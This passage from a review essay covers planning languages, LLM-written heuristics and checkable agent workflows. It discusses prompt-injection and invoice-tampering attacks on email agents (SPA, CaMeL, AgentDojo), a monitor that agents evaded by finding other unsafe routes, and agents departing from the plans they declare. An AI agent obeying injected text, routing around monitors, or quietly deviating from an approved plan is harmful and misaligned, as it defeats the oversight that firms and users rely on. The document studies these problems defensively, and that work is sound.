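Defining activities in Java makes work harder for the scheduler, the program that adds activities to the plan automatically. It can infer little about an activity's preconditions, effects or duration from the code, so it has to insert the activity, simulate the result and withdraw the activity if something goes wrong. Dailis and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation. They suggested letting engineers declare how long an activity takes and how it affects resources such as power. Declared effects would also add an ability the system lacked: a user could ask for a desired state, and the system could work out which activities would bring it about.

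For the scheduler's goals, the Aerie team chose a more declarative language. In an earlier NASA system, modellers had to translate the operations team's goals into step-by-step code. The new language was meant to make goals modular and readable, and to let people with little programming experience write them. It offered a few standard forms:

- a recurrence goal repeats an activity at regular intervals
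- a coexistence goal places one activity for each occurrence of some event
- a cardinality goal requires a certain number of activities, or a certain total duration
- a composite goal joins other goals with "and" or "or"

Europa Clipper, the mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, soon needed more than this. Suppose its planners want three images on every flyby. A coexistence goal gives one image for each flyby, and a cardinality goal gives three in the whole plan. In 2023 the language could not combine the two. It now seems to have at least a partial solution, because NASA's *Goals* describes an option that restarts the count in each of a set of time windows.

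Other goals are harder to fit into standard forms. Maillard, Jorritsma and Schaffer (2021), in *Sailing Towards an Expressive Scheduling Language for Europa Clipper*, give the realistic example of calibrating a plasma instrument by rolling the spacecraft. The roll should happen once per moon encounter, except at Ganymede, at certain distances from Jupiter and the moon, and never during another activity that needs to point the spacecraft. The scheduler has to park the solar arrays before the roll and return them to tracking the Sun afterwards. It should choose the starting position that least exposes a cooling unit. A roll that calibrates the magnetometer also counts if it meets five further conditions.

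The declarative language can express the timing, but none of the goal types NASA documents has a field for minimising exposure. One option recognises activities already in the plan by comparing their types and parameters, so it could not by itself establish that the solar arrays were parked during a magnetometer roll. Maillard and colleagues had foreseen such cases, and their prototype accepted a procedural goal, a black-box function that takes the current schedule and returns new activities.

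By 2023, Dailis and colleagues had concluded that users needed a way to supply their own scheduling logic. NASA's *Scheduling & Constraints* now encourages new users to use procedures that run on the Java virtual machine. NASA calls the declarative language "significantly less capable" and expects the difference to grow, but says declarative goals are simpler to write where they suffice.

Procedures have drawbacks too. Here is a goal to calibrate an instrument every hour, first in a simplified declarative notation and then as a procedure in Python.

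```
RecurrenceGoal { activity: Calibrate, interval: 1 hour }
```

```python
def calibrate_every_hour(plan):
    for time in plan.every_hour():
        plan.create("Calibrate", time)
```

If a planner runs the declarative goal twice, the second run changes nothing, because the scheduler adds calibrations only where they are missing. Running the procedure again adds a second calibration every hour. NASA's *Scheduling* uses a similar example to warn programmers to check whether the goal is already met. Its improved version looks for an existing activity at each exact time, so it would still ignore a calibration that somebody had placed by hand at 10:05. Programmers may also reuse old simulation results to save time, but NASA leaves them to decide whether those results still match the plan.

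The two lines of the procedure are no harder to read than the declarative goal, but a reader can easily miss that they leave out a check. The recurrence goal includes that check for every user, while the procedure's author has to remember to add it.

PlanDev's move to procedures changes how the system builds a plan, but the plan is still a list of activities with times and parameters, which anyone can inspect. Users can write constraints, such as a limit on the combined data rate of two instruments, and PlanDev highlights any violations after a simulation. So an auditor can check a finished plan against the flight rules without reading the procedure that produced it.

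However, the scheduler doesn't use these constraints while it works, because a violation doesn't show what caused it or how to fix it. If the scheduler keeps breaking a rule, users can write a separate condition that restricts where goals may place activities. The mission then has two versions of the same rule, and someone may update only one.

### Search advice written by language models

PDDL models contain no advice on how to search for a plan, so researchers spent decades building general methods to guide the search. Language models can now write such advice for a particular domain, in ordinary code and at little cost.

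In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model the PDDL description of a domain, two sample problems, two examples of heuristics for other domains and some code from a simple planner. They asked it for a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal. The model wrote 25 versions, and the researchers kept the one that did best on a set of training problems. Their experiments cost about seven dollars in total.

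One domain shows why this can work. A person walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners along the way to tighten nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. In the delete relaxation, a single spanner can tighten every nut, so a planner relying on it may walk past the others. The model's function assigns each nut its own spanner and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners. The planner solved 70 of 90 problems with this function and 30 with each of the traditional heuristics.

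Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, used no PDDL in the planner. They wrote the actions and the goal test by hand in Rust, a general-purpose language, and had models write heuristics in Rust too. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, looked for one heuristic that would work in every domain. Models repeatedly rewrote C++ programs, and the system kept those that gave good guidance or ran fast.

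| Study | What the models wrote | Problems | Solved | Best single traditional heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | one Python heuristic for each domain | 720 | 373 | 324 |
| Tuisov and colleagues | up to ten Rust heuristics, tried in turn | 360 | 247 | 217 |
| Gestrin and Seipp | one C++ heuristic for all domains | 720 | 368 | 352 |

Corrêa and colleagues' result is more impressive than it looks, because their planner was a slow Python program written for teaching, while the one they compared it with was optimised C++. In the same Python planner, a standard heuristic solved 243 problems. In Tuisov and colleagues' test, a combination of six traditional heuristics solved 295, more than any model's. But the combination's designers had picked the six by their results on the same problems, which gave it an unfair advantage. The models in the first two studies date from 2025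 and are well behind those of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

Declared actions remain useful despite these results. Corrêa and colleagues' models took the PDDL description as input. Gestrin and Seipp's best heuristic is a variant of a well-known one based on the delete relaxation, which the planner computes from declared preconditions and effects. Tuisov and colleagues ran the same simple heuristic in two systems, and it solved 202 problems in an established planner that reads PDDL and 141 in their Rust version. Leaving PDDL may have reduced the number of problems solved, although the two programs differ in other ways.

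For an auditor, code that only guides the search is fairly harmless. The search algorithm still applies the actions according to the model, so a bad heuristic wastes time but can't produce an invalid plan. But if the heuristic wrongly marks a state as a dead end, the planner may discard the only route to the goal and report that none exists. Such a report therefore needs a certificate, no matter who wrote the heuristic.

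Code that defines the actions needs closer attention. Tuisov and colleagues translated the competition problems into Rust by hand, then checked each plan against the original PDDL with the validator VAL, which would expose any translation error that led to an invalid plan. They also tested a version of Pacman, where the models' heuristics solved 16 of 20 problems and a simple hand-written one solved 14. Pacman had no PDDL model, so they checked its plans by running them in the Rust code. If that code had let Pacman walk through a wall, both the planner and the check would have accepted a plan that did so.

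Some generated heuristics are easier to read than others. Corrêa and colleagues told the model to explain each function's assumptions and steps in a comment, and the spanner heuristic takes only a paragraph to describe. Gestrin and Seipp found two of their evolved heuristics interpretable but called the principle of another "difficult to parse". That heuristic combines distances, levels and weights in a formula that no person designed. An auditor can accept a hard-to-read heuristic as long as a validator checks the plans.

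### Giving a task network to a language model

In those studies, models wrote code to help a planner. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) instead gave language models a hierarchical task network to help them act. They call its contents procedural knowledge but store them as data: a list of tasks, the subtasks of each, and a condition for deciding when a task is complete.

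The network divides a travel booking into four subtasks: understanding the request, choosing a flight out, choosing a flight back and choosing somewhere to stay. The system gives the model one subtask at a time, with only the information it needs. The model reads and writes files until it considers the subtask finished, then requests a check. Another call to a language model compares the files with the condition, for example that the notes contain a suitable flight's number and cost. If the check succeeds, the system moves to the next subtask; otherwise, it returns feedback.

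Hsiao and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple inequality. Dividing a job into n subtasks helps if

P(whole job) < P(subtask 1) × P(subtask 2) × … × P(subtask n),

where P is the model's probability of success. With four subtasks and a 95% chance of completing each, the model finishes the whole job about 81% of the time. At 80% each, the figure falls to 41%, and the model might do better if left to tackle the job in one go. The method therefore depends on subtasks that are much easier than the whole.

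Hsiao and colleagues tested the networks on four benchmarks, two from earlier work and two of their own. Hand-written networks made the subtasks easy enough that models with 20 or 70 billion parameters could outperform a 120-billion-parameter model without a network. Networks written by language models also improved performance overall, but the gains were smaller and the results were mixed.

This result is compatible with the success of model-written heuristics. In both cases, a written description of the task made a program more effective, whether the description listed actions or subtasks. However, four benchmarks are a small sample, and more capable models may need less help. The best networks also required expert labour, which has always been the main drawback of HTN planning.

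The network makes the intended order of work easy to read, but its checks are much weaker than a plan validator's. A language model decides whether notes meet a requirement written in English, and it could accept a flight on the wrong day.

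## Can the workflows of language-model agents be checked before they run?

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools, the model outputs a request to use one of them, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation before running the model again. The loop usually ends when the model stops requesting tools. Hsiao and colleagues' task networks give such an agent one subtask at a time, but a second model call decides whether each subtask is complete. Other groups have written agents' workflows in small languages so that a program can check them for faults before the agent starts.

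### Three ways to direct an agent

Suppose the warehouse firm wants an agent to pay its suppliers, and a manager has to approve any payment over €1,000. The simplest method is to put the whole procedure in the prompt:

> Read the invoice. If the total is over €1,000, ask a manager for approval. Pay the invoice, then file it.

Anyone can read this rule, but only the model applies it. Nothing stops the agent from paying first and asking afterwards.

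The second method embeds the workflow in Python, usually with a library such as LangGraph or CrewAI.

```python
total = ask_model("What is the total in euros?", invoice)
if total > 1000:
    ask_manager(invoice)
pay(invoice)
file(invoice)
```

Here the model only reads the total, and Python compares it with the limit. The third method divides the work the same way but stores the workflow as data, shown here in a simplified notation.

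```yaml
workflow:
  - task: "Return the total of {{invoice}} in euros"
    save_as: total
  - if: total > 1000
    then:
      - input: "Approve payment of {{total}}?"
        save_as: answer
  - task: "Pay {{invoice}}, then file it"
```

### AgentSPEX

The notation above is based on *AgentSPEX*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for the third method. They say that a prompt leaves the control flow implicit, and that Python frameworks tie a workflow so closely to programming that other people find it hard to change, maintain or share.

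AgentSPEX has about a dozen constructs. They cover branches, loops, parallel work, variables, questions to the user and calls to other workflows. Two constructs call the model: a `task` starts a new conversation, while a `step` continues an existing one. A workflow runs like this:

1. The interpreter checks the workflow's structure and fills in its parameters.
2. It goes through the operations in order, and follows branches and loops itself. Each operation gets a number, such as 3.2.1.
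3. At a `task` or `step`, the executor sends the model the instruction and runs the tools it requests, until the model answers without a request or reaches a limit.
4. The system saves the answer under the name the author chose, records a checkpoint and moves on.

The model therefore can't skip or reorder operations. But within an operation, it is as unconstrained as any other agent. In the last task above, for example, it could file the invoice before paying it, or pay it twice.

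Wang and colleagues tested whether enforcement helps by comparing it, on five benchmarks, with a version that put the same workflow in a prompt but did not force the model to follow it. They also tried a single prompt that contained all the necessary information. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Single prompt | Workflow in the prompt | Workflow enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
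| SciBench (chemistry) | 213 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
| StemEZ (physical chemistry) | 216 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 90 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 83.3 |
| ELAIPBench (AI papers) | 403 | 37.2 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 120 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.0 |

Enforcing the workflow gave the best results every time, but the gains on the three chemistry benchmarks amount to six, four and five questions. The gain of about forty questions on ELAIPBench is much stronger evidence. On that benchmark and on ChemBench, putting the workflow in the prompt gave worse results than using no workflow. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had to interpret the workflow and solve the problem at the same time. Enforcement also changed the information available to the model at each point, because a `task` receives only what its author passes on, so the comparison can't separate the benefit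 of a fixed order from that of a shorter conversation.

They also argue that changing the underlying model disrupts agents more when their prompts and control flow are mixed together in Python. They ran three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, first with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with its successor.

| Agent | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSPEX | 77.2% | 77.0% |
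| mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Live-SWE-agent | 78.0% | 71.2% |

One change of model is too little evidence to support the general claim. Live-SWE-agent solved far fewer issues after the change, but mini-SWE-agent, also a Python program, solved only six fewer.

### Searching a workflow for unapproved payments

Wang and colleagues also say that workflows are difficult to verify when their control flow is in general-purpose code. But a firm may still be able to write a workflow in Python that it can check. A LangGraph program builds a graph of steps before it runs any of them, and other programs can read that graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows from four Python frameworks this way.

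Each framework needs its own extractor. LangGraph lists nodes and edges explicitly. Google's Agent Development Kit nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops, which the extractor flattens. AutoGen specifies which agent speaks after which, and CrewAI has a list of tasks and a rule for their order. The extractors turn all of these into one kind of graph, whose nodes have types such as tool, model, router (a node that chooses a branch) and human. Agentproof then runs six checks:

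- The start leads to every exit.
- Every node that the start leads to also leads to an exit.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge that leaves a router carries a condition.
- At least one node is a human step.
- Every tool node names its tools.

The third check finds a fault that testers could easily miss. In one of Xavier and colleagues' examples, an agent sorts emails by urgency and drafts replies, but the developer forgot to connect the drafts for normal emails to the step that sends them. The agent would write those replies and then stop without sending them.

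The payment workflow has four nodes.

```
read_invoice   → human_approval   (total over €1,000)
read_invoice   → pay              (other totals)
human_approval → pay
pay            → file
```

Suppose the firm's bank now wants a person to approve every payment, whatever the amount. This graph passes all six checks, because the fifth only looks for a human step somewhere in the graph. Agentproof has a stricter, optional check for a list of sensitive tools, which here contains only `pay`:

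1. Remove the human steps and their edges. This leaves read_invoice → pay and pay → file.
2. Search from the start. The search reaches `pay`.
3. Report the path read_invoice → pay, which involves no human.

If the programmer deletes the second edge of the original graph, the search no longer gets past `read_invoice`. This proves, without running the agent, that every path to `pay` in the graph goes through `human_approval`.

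The repaired workflow still has a serious fault. The only edge out of `human_approval` leads to `pay`, so the firm pays even if the manager refuses. The Python and YAML versions have the same fault because neither uses the manager's answer. An agent given only the prompt would probably not pay if the manager refused. The check proves that the workflow asks a person, but it was not set up to examine the edges that determine what happens after the person answers.

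The result also depends on the extractor. Agentproof recognises a human step in LangGraph by the word "human" in the node's name, so it would mistake a node called `manager_approval` for a model step and raise a false alarm. The graph shows only the tools that a node declares, so if the Python function behind `read_invoice` also called the bank, the search would miss the payment. A reader of a SHOP2 domain can similarly miss a rule inside an external function.

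Agentproof expresses rules about order in a small policy language with seven forms. It turns each policy into an automaton with a few states and explores every reachable combination of graph node and automaton state. Xavier and colleagues give the example `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which they label "Deploy approval". As they define this form, an approval has to come after each deployment and before the next, although the label suggests that approval comes first. A workflow that deploys once and never gets approval passes this check, because a pending approval doesn't count as a violation.

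The six checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. The team's example workflows have 5 to 12 nodes, so speed is no obstacle. Checking a workflow is much easier than solving a classical planning problem because the graph ignores data and the search treats every branch as possible. If the graph is accurate and none of its paths breaks a policy, no run can break that policy. But Agentproof may also report a path that the actual conditions rule out, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. Agentproof found structural defects in five of their 18 test workflows and found that ten lacked a human step. The team wrote these workflows themselves and included typical defects on purpose, so the results provide little evidence of how common such faults are in use.

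### Following the information

A graph shows which step comes next, but not what each step knows. When the seventh step of an agent's work goes wrong, a developer often can't tell what the model had in front of it at that point. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, designed a language in which every step has to declare its inputs. A decision about a payment might look like this:

```
<- payment decision
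    <= decide whether to pay
    <- invoice total
    <- supplier's contract
```

The lines at the bottom are the inputs, the line with `<=` is the operation, and the top line is the result. The system gives the step only these two inputs. If the email that came with the invoice contains the sentence "Pay this today", that sentence won't reach the step unless an earlier step copied it into one of the inputs. NormCode also separates operations that call a model from those that only move data, such as selecting an item or going through a list. An auditor can therefore see which results depended on a model.

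NormCode's compiler ensures that every step has a type, declared inputs and the resources it needs. It doesn't establish that the plan will achieve its goal, and it leaves the program that runs the plan to detect circular dependencies. Guan and colleagues tested NormCode by running its own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps, and by using it to add numbers of up to 150 digits, which it did without error. The second test is weak evidence about agents, because ordinary Python did the arithmetic. Declared inputs narrow the search for a mistake, but they don't show which input influenced the model's output.

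*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses declared inputs to stop attacks. An agent that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. An attacker can also do harm without instructions, for instance by changing the account number on an invoice.

In SPA, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker accepts or rejects the plan, and an interpreter carries out an accepted plan exactly as written. The planning model doesn't receive the results and can't revise the plan. A plan can contain six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, have a separate model with no tools interpret text, show something to the user, branch, and loop over a list.

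The plan language excludes arbitrary computation. A tool's arguments can only be fixed values, earlier results, parts of those results, or lists and records built from these. A condition can only use one of eight tests, such as "equals", "less than" or "exists". A plan's author can't hide a clock in a condition the way the programmer of `deliver` did, because reading the clock would require a visible step that calls a clock tool. The checker can therefore find everything an action depends on by reading the plan once.

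It gives every value two labels, one for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. A result is as secret as its most secret input and only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy one. If C stands for secrecy and I for trustworthiness, information may go from a source s to a destination d when

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s).

The destination must be cleared for the secret, and the source must be as trustworthy as the destination requires. The labels don't have to form a single scale, but two levels of secrecy and two of trust are enough here. Suppose the firm's payment tool requires trusted input, and the user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice.

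| Step in the plan | Label of the result | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| fetch the email | untrusted, because outsiders write emails | allow |
| have the separate model extract the total and account | untrusted, like its input | allow |
| pay that total to that account | | reject |

Taking the account and total from the firm's own records may not be enough. If the plan pays only when the total in the email is below €1,000, the email still affects whether a payment happens. The checker therefore treats everything inside that branch as untrusted and rejects the payment again. If the labels are right, passing this check proves that no outsider's text can influence a payment. The rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work, because paying an invoice means acting on a figure that someone else supplied.

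Girrens and Wang measured the effect of the label check on the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, with a small model as planner. Without the check, the agent completed 53% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 attempts. With the check, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29% of the tasks. Most of the attacks probably failed even without the check because the agent wrote its plan before reading any outside text. The labels are meant to stop attacks that change only a value, but Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark mainly tests injected text and is a weak test of attacks that lie dormant in stored results.

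The restrictions on computation also prevent a plan from adding two numbers. To total two invoices, it has to call a suitable tool or the separate model, which may get the sum wrong.

### Proofs that assume the model succeeds

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with AgentSPEX's, goes further and applies the proof assistant Lean to agent workflows. It first checks their structure, for example that no step reads a variable before another step has written it. A language model then gives each step preconditions and postconditions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever each later step requires. For the invoice, the first task might have the postcondition "total is a number", which is also a precondition of the comparison with €1,000.

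This resembles the validation of the cart plan, but the assumptions are different. In the warehouse model, `load` puts the parcel on the cart by definition. Lean4Agent instead relies on an assumption, called LLMExec, that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets the step's postconditions. The assumption is only that such a result exists, so a proof shows that each step's preconditions will hold if all the earlier steps succeed, but not that those steps will succeed.

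Even so, the method finds faults that are easy to overlook. One workflow for repairing software had this form, with the wording simplified here:

```yaml
- task: "Find the cause of the bug and note the evidence"
- task: "Check the fix against the evidence you noted"
```

The instructions make sense in English, but each `task` starts a new conversation, so the second model call doesn't have the full evidence. A reader would have to remember the difference between `task` and `step` to notice the problem.

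To test whether these faults matter, Wang and colleagues had a model write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they chose three that passed the Lean checks and three that failed, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software issues, the passing workflows solved 58% on average and the failing ones 43%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the averages were 37% and 28%. The passing workflows did better with every model on both benchmarks, but the test covered only twelve workflows. The passing software workflows also had better retry loops and more precise variables, so any check that favoured carefully written workflows might have given a similar result.

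The team also read all 1,460 conditions the model had written for these workflows and found 36 wrong, mostly because they were too weak. Correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed.

### Instructions that only a model can interpret

A condition such as "total is a number" is easy to test, but it is much harder to write a condition for an instruction such as "summarise the findings". A checker can establish in advance that the findings exist before this step, that the summary has a name and that a later step receives it, but not that the summary will mention the most important finding.

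An example in the AgentSPEX paper unintentionally shows that checks can miss a mistake in an instruction. The paper verifies a small workflow that collects a paper's title, citation and abstract. The instruction for the abstract begins "Use get_abstract_from_url tool to retrieve the bibtex", although BibTeX is a citation format and the previous step has already fetched the citation. Somebody probably copied the earlier instruction and forgot to change a word. The workflow passed both the check before the run and the check of its trace. The condition on that step's result required only that something called "abstract" exist. In the run that Wang and colleagues print, the model ignored the mistake and returned the abstract. The model's freedom was useful here, because a stricter interpreter would have followed the instruction as written, but nobody can prove in advance that the model will correct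 the next mistake.

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes the more general problem. An agent's "program" is spread over prompts, tools, memories and workflows, and the agent may rewrite some of these while it runs. Some conditions also have no exact test. For example, a cooking agent may have to check whether food is rotten, and the only way to do so may be to use a fallible model. The paper adds that a specification covers only what its writers thought of. If a rule requires an agent to read an email before answering it, an agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then answers has still followed the rule.

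Someone also has to translate the requirements into a form that a checker can use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. Most were valid PDDL, so a syntax checker would have accepted them. Lean4Agent's model made far fewer errors, but its task was easier because it wrote short conditions for single steps rather than a whole domain model. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, and newer models may translate much better.

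### Compiling procedures from English

Most firms already have written procedures, and few will rewrite them by hand in YAML or NormCode. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTIC, a compiler that converts such procedures into workflows in which each step lists the artifacts (named intermediate results) it reads and writes.

One of their examples shows why this might help. A clinic sends patients to a complex-care programme if they have a high risk score or a recent acute illness. An agent with the full text may misread "or" as "and", or rely on the doctor's letter instead of the hospital records. In the compiled workflow, one step works out the risk score and another decides on complex care. The second step receives only the score and the record of recent treatment.

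The compiler works in four stages:

1. A language model drafts the workflow.
2. A program estimates how many branches and how much information each step has to handle, and the model splits steps that are too demanding.
3. A static check confirms that the artifacts a step reads are available on every path to it. Suppose a procedure retrieves the medical records of high-risk patients, then cross-checks every patient's treatment. If the cross-check needs the records, the compiler reports that they are missing for everyone else.
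4. Language models compare the original with the compiled version piece by piece, and work through invented cases in both.

The third stage can prove something about the workflow, but the fourth provides only evidence because fallible models do the comparing. In one case, the fourth stage still caught a draft that checked whether a patient had a referral but not whether the referral came from someone entitled to make one.

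Xu and colleagues tested the result on 488 cases from 11 kinds of work, with three inexpensive models as executors. They also had a coding agent turn each procedure into a Python program that could call a model. The table gives the average percentage of cases solved.

| Version of the procedure | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| original text | 62 | 46 | 60 |
| a model's rewrite of the text | 66 | 46 | 76 |
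| a coding agent's Python program | 73 | 73 | 72 |
| ARTIC's compiled workflow | 85 | 82 | 85 |

The compiled workflows were also more consistent. They got about 72% of 25 medical cases right in all ten repeated runs, compared with 16% for the original text. Compiling a procedure cost less than three dollars on average.

The average hides a clear failure on warehouse inspections, where Qwen3-235B solved 80% of the cases from the original text but only 50% from the compiled workflow. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores in this domain to steps that need a model's judgement, but that doesn't explain why the same model did better with the original text. The compiled workflow may have left out something the model needed, in which case four stages of checking missed the omission.

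ARTIC doesn't settle the choice between data and code either. A Python script runs its compiled workflows and selects the next step. The coding agent also wrote Python, so the difference probably comes from the declared artifacts, the smaller steps and the checks rather than the programming language.

### Agents that write code

Many agents act by writing programs. Suppose the firm wants to know how much it owes suppliers whose contracts end this December. An agent that can only make structured tool calls, each with a tool's name and a list of arguments, might fetch and read 200 invoices one by one and add up the amounts itself. An agent that writes code can do the same job with one short program.

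```python
owed = sum(i.total for i in invoices()
           if contract(i.supplier).ends.month == 12)
```

Python adds up the 200 invoices without arithmetic mistakes, and the model reads only the total, which saves money. SPA's plan language can't express this sum without a tool built for it. A firm that allows only structured calls has to foresee every such tool it will need.

The SWE-bench results are a fair test of agents that act by writing code, because mini-SWE-agent writes shell commands and Live-SWE-agent also writes its own tools while it runs. With Opus 4.5, they solved 76.8% and 78.0% of the issues, and AgentSPEX's declared workflow solved 77.2%, so declaring the workflow made little difference on this kind of work. AgentSPEX's agents can also run code, so the test compares a fixed workflow with a loop in which the agent chooses each step, and doesn't isolate the effect of structured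 calls.

The coding agent's programs in Xu and colleagues' study are further evidence, although the agent wrote each program once, in advance, rather than a new one for every action. On average, these programs scored higher than the original text with all three models. Their scores hardly changed from one model to another, probably because many of them relied on fixed rules such as searching for keywords. The programs solved every patient intake case but at most 12% of the medical cases, where the keywords were not enough.

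Static analysis can recover some of what a declared workflow offers. For the program above, an analyser can list the calls to `invoices`, `contract` and `sum`. If the firm knows that none of them changes anything, it can let the program run without review. If the program also called `pay`, the analyser could search for a path that gets there without approval, much as Agentproof does. But Python also lets a program choose a function while it runs:

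```python
getattr(bank, action)(invoice)
```

If `action` comes from an email, no analyser can tell beforehand whether this line pays the invoice or prints it. The firm can refuse programs that contain such constructs, which leaves it with a restricted plan language that uses Python's syntax. An engineer can review a fixed workflow once, but the agent writes a new program for each job, so the firm also needs a check that runs automatically every time.

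A sandbox limits what code can do without analysing it. SPA sometimes has a model write code to convert data between tools, and runs it in a restricted interpreter with a fixed set of functions. It can also run tools in containers with no network access, a read-only file system and a time limit. A program in such a container can't send the firm's invoices to a stranger, whatever its code contains. But an agent that pays suppliers needs access to the bank, and a sandbox that allows payments doesn't check whether they are correct. It also wouldn't catch the error in the program for December, which counts contracts that end in December of any year.

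In the CaMeL system, as Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program, a second model reads the untrusted text, and the system records where each value came from and who may receive it. The system checks these records whenever the program calls a tool. Because the check uses the actual values, it need not reject a program because of a branch that never runs. However, it may stop a job halfway, for example after the agent has paid only some of the invoices.

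Blocking single actions may also be less effective than it appears. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it is a reason to check the whole plan where one exists.

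## Does an agent do what its declared plan says?

SPA's interpreter runs an accepted plan exactly as written, but many other agents write a plan, keep it as text in the conversation, and choose each action as they go. They can depart from the plan, as could the payment agent whose procedure was only in its prompt, so an auditor's approval of the plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

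The outcome doesn't necessarily show whether an agent followed its plan. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about code. It gave the same correct answer in two runs, but in one of them it hadn't looked anything up. An auditor therefore has to compare the trace with the plan. Plan adherence is the degree to which the trace matches the plan.

### Agents and the plans they write

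Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured adherence with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from four benchmarks. They were the software issues of SWE-bench Verified, 134 household jobs in a text simulation called ALFWorld, and 1,341 and 204 web tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena. Each agent worked under three conditions:

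1. **No plan.** The model chooses one action at a time, after seeing the result of the last.
2. **Plan in the prompt.** The model writes a plan first, then works in the same way with the plan in front of it.
3. **Enforced plan.** The model chooses one of four kinds of plan, and a program written for that kind controls the order of work.

A predefined plan is fixed once work begins, while a sequential plan can change after every step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. In a search, the model writes up to four complete plans, the system tries each from a fresh start, and a model picks the most promising result.

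For the second condition, a rule-based checker compared each plan with its trace. It ignored text in the plan that didn't describe an action and required every remaining step to occur in the declared order, but allowed extra actions between steps. For example, an agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop could look at two countertops before it found the mug.

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

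| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

Oota and colleagues' abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which excludes Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. WebArena was the only benchmark on which any model kept to its plan more than half the time.

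Adherence fell steeply as plans got longer, partly because the checker fails a run for a single missing step. The chances of completing each step multiply, as they did for Hsiao and colleagues' subtasks. At 85% reliability per step, an agent would pass on 52% of four-step plans but only 20% of ten-step plans. The drop matters to auditors whatever its cause, because the plans most in need of review are usually the long ones.

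### What enforcement changed

Oota and colleagues report that enforcing a plan, rather than only putting it in the prompt, raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. These results are for whichever kind of enforced plan did best when applied to every task. The gains were smaller when the system enforced the kind the model had chosen.

| Benchmark (DeepSeek-V4) | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Model's choice enforced | Best single kind enforced |
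|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

Search has an advantage because it tries each task about three times. To measure the effect of the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues gave the agent without a plan three attempts at each ALFWorld task and had the same judge choose among them. It solved 53%, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the 92%. On SWE-bench, though, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search.

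The models were poor at choosing which kind of plan to use for each task. When the researchers randomly shuffled a model's choices among the tasks, its success rate stayed about the same.

Enforcing the order also didn't ensure that the agent finished the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged about 14 steps, of which it completed two within its limit of 24 actions. It completed the whole plan in only 0.5% of runs, yet hierarchical plans were the most successful kind on that benchmark. An auditor who saw that the executor enforced the plan and that the issue was fixed might reasonably assume that all 14 steps had taken place, but would almost always be wrong.

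Reading the plans also did little to predict success. A model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.18. When DeepSeek-V4's plans were only in the prompt, they scored 2.84 and 48% of runs succeeded. Its search plans scored lower, at 2.53, but over 90% of runs succeeded.

### Plans that developers supply

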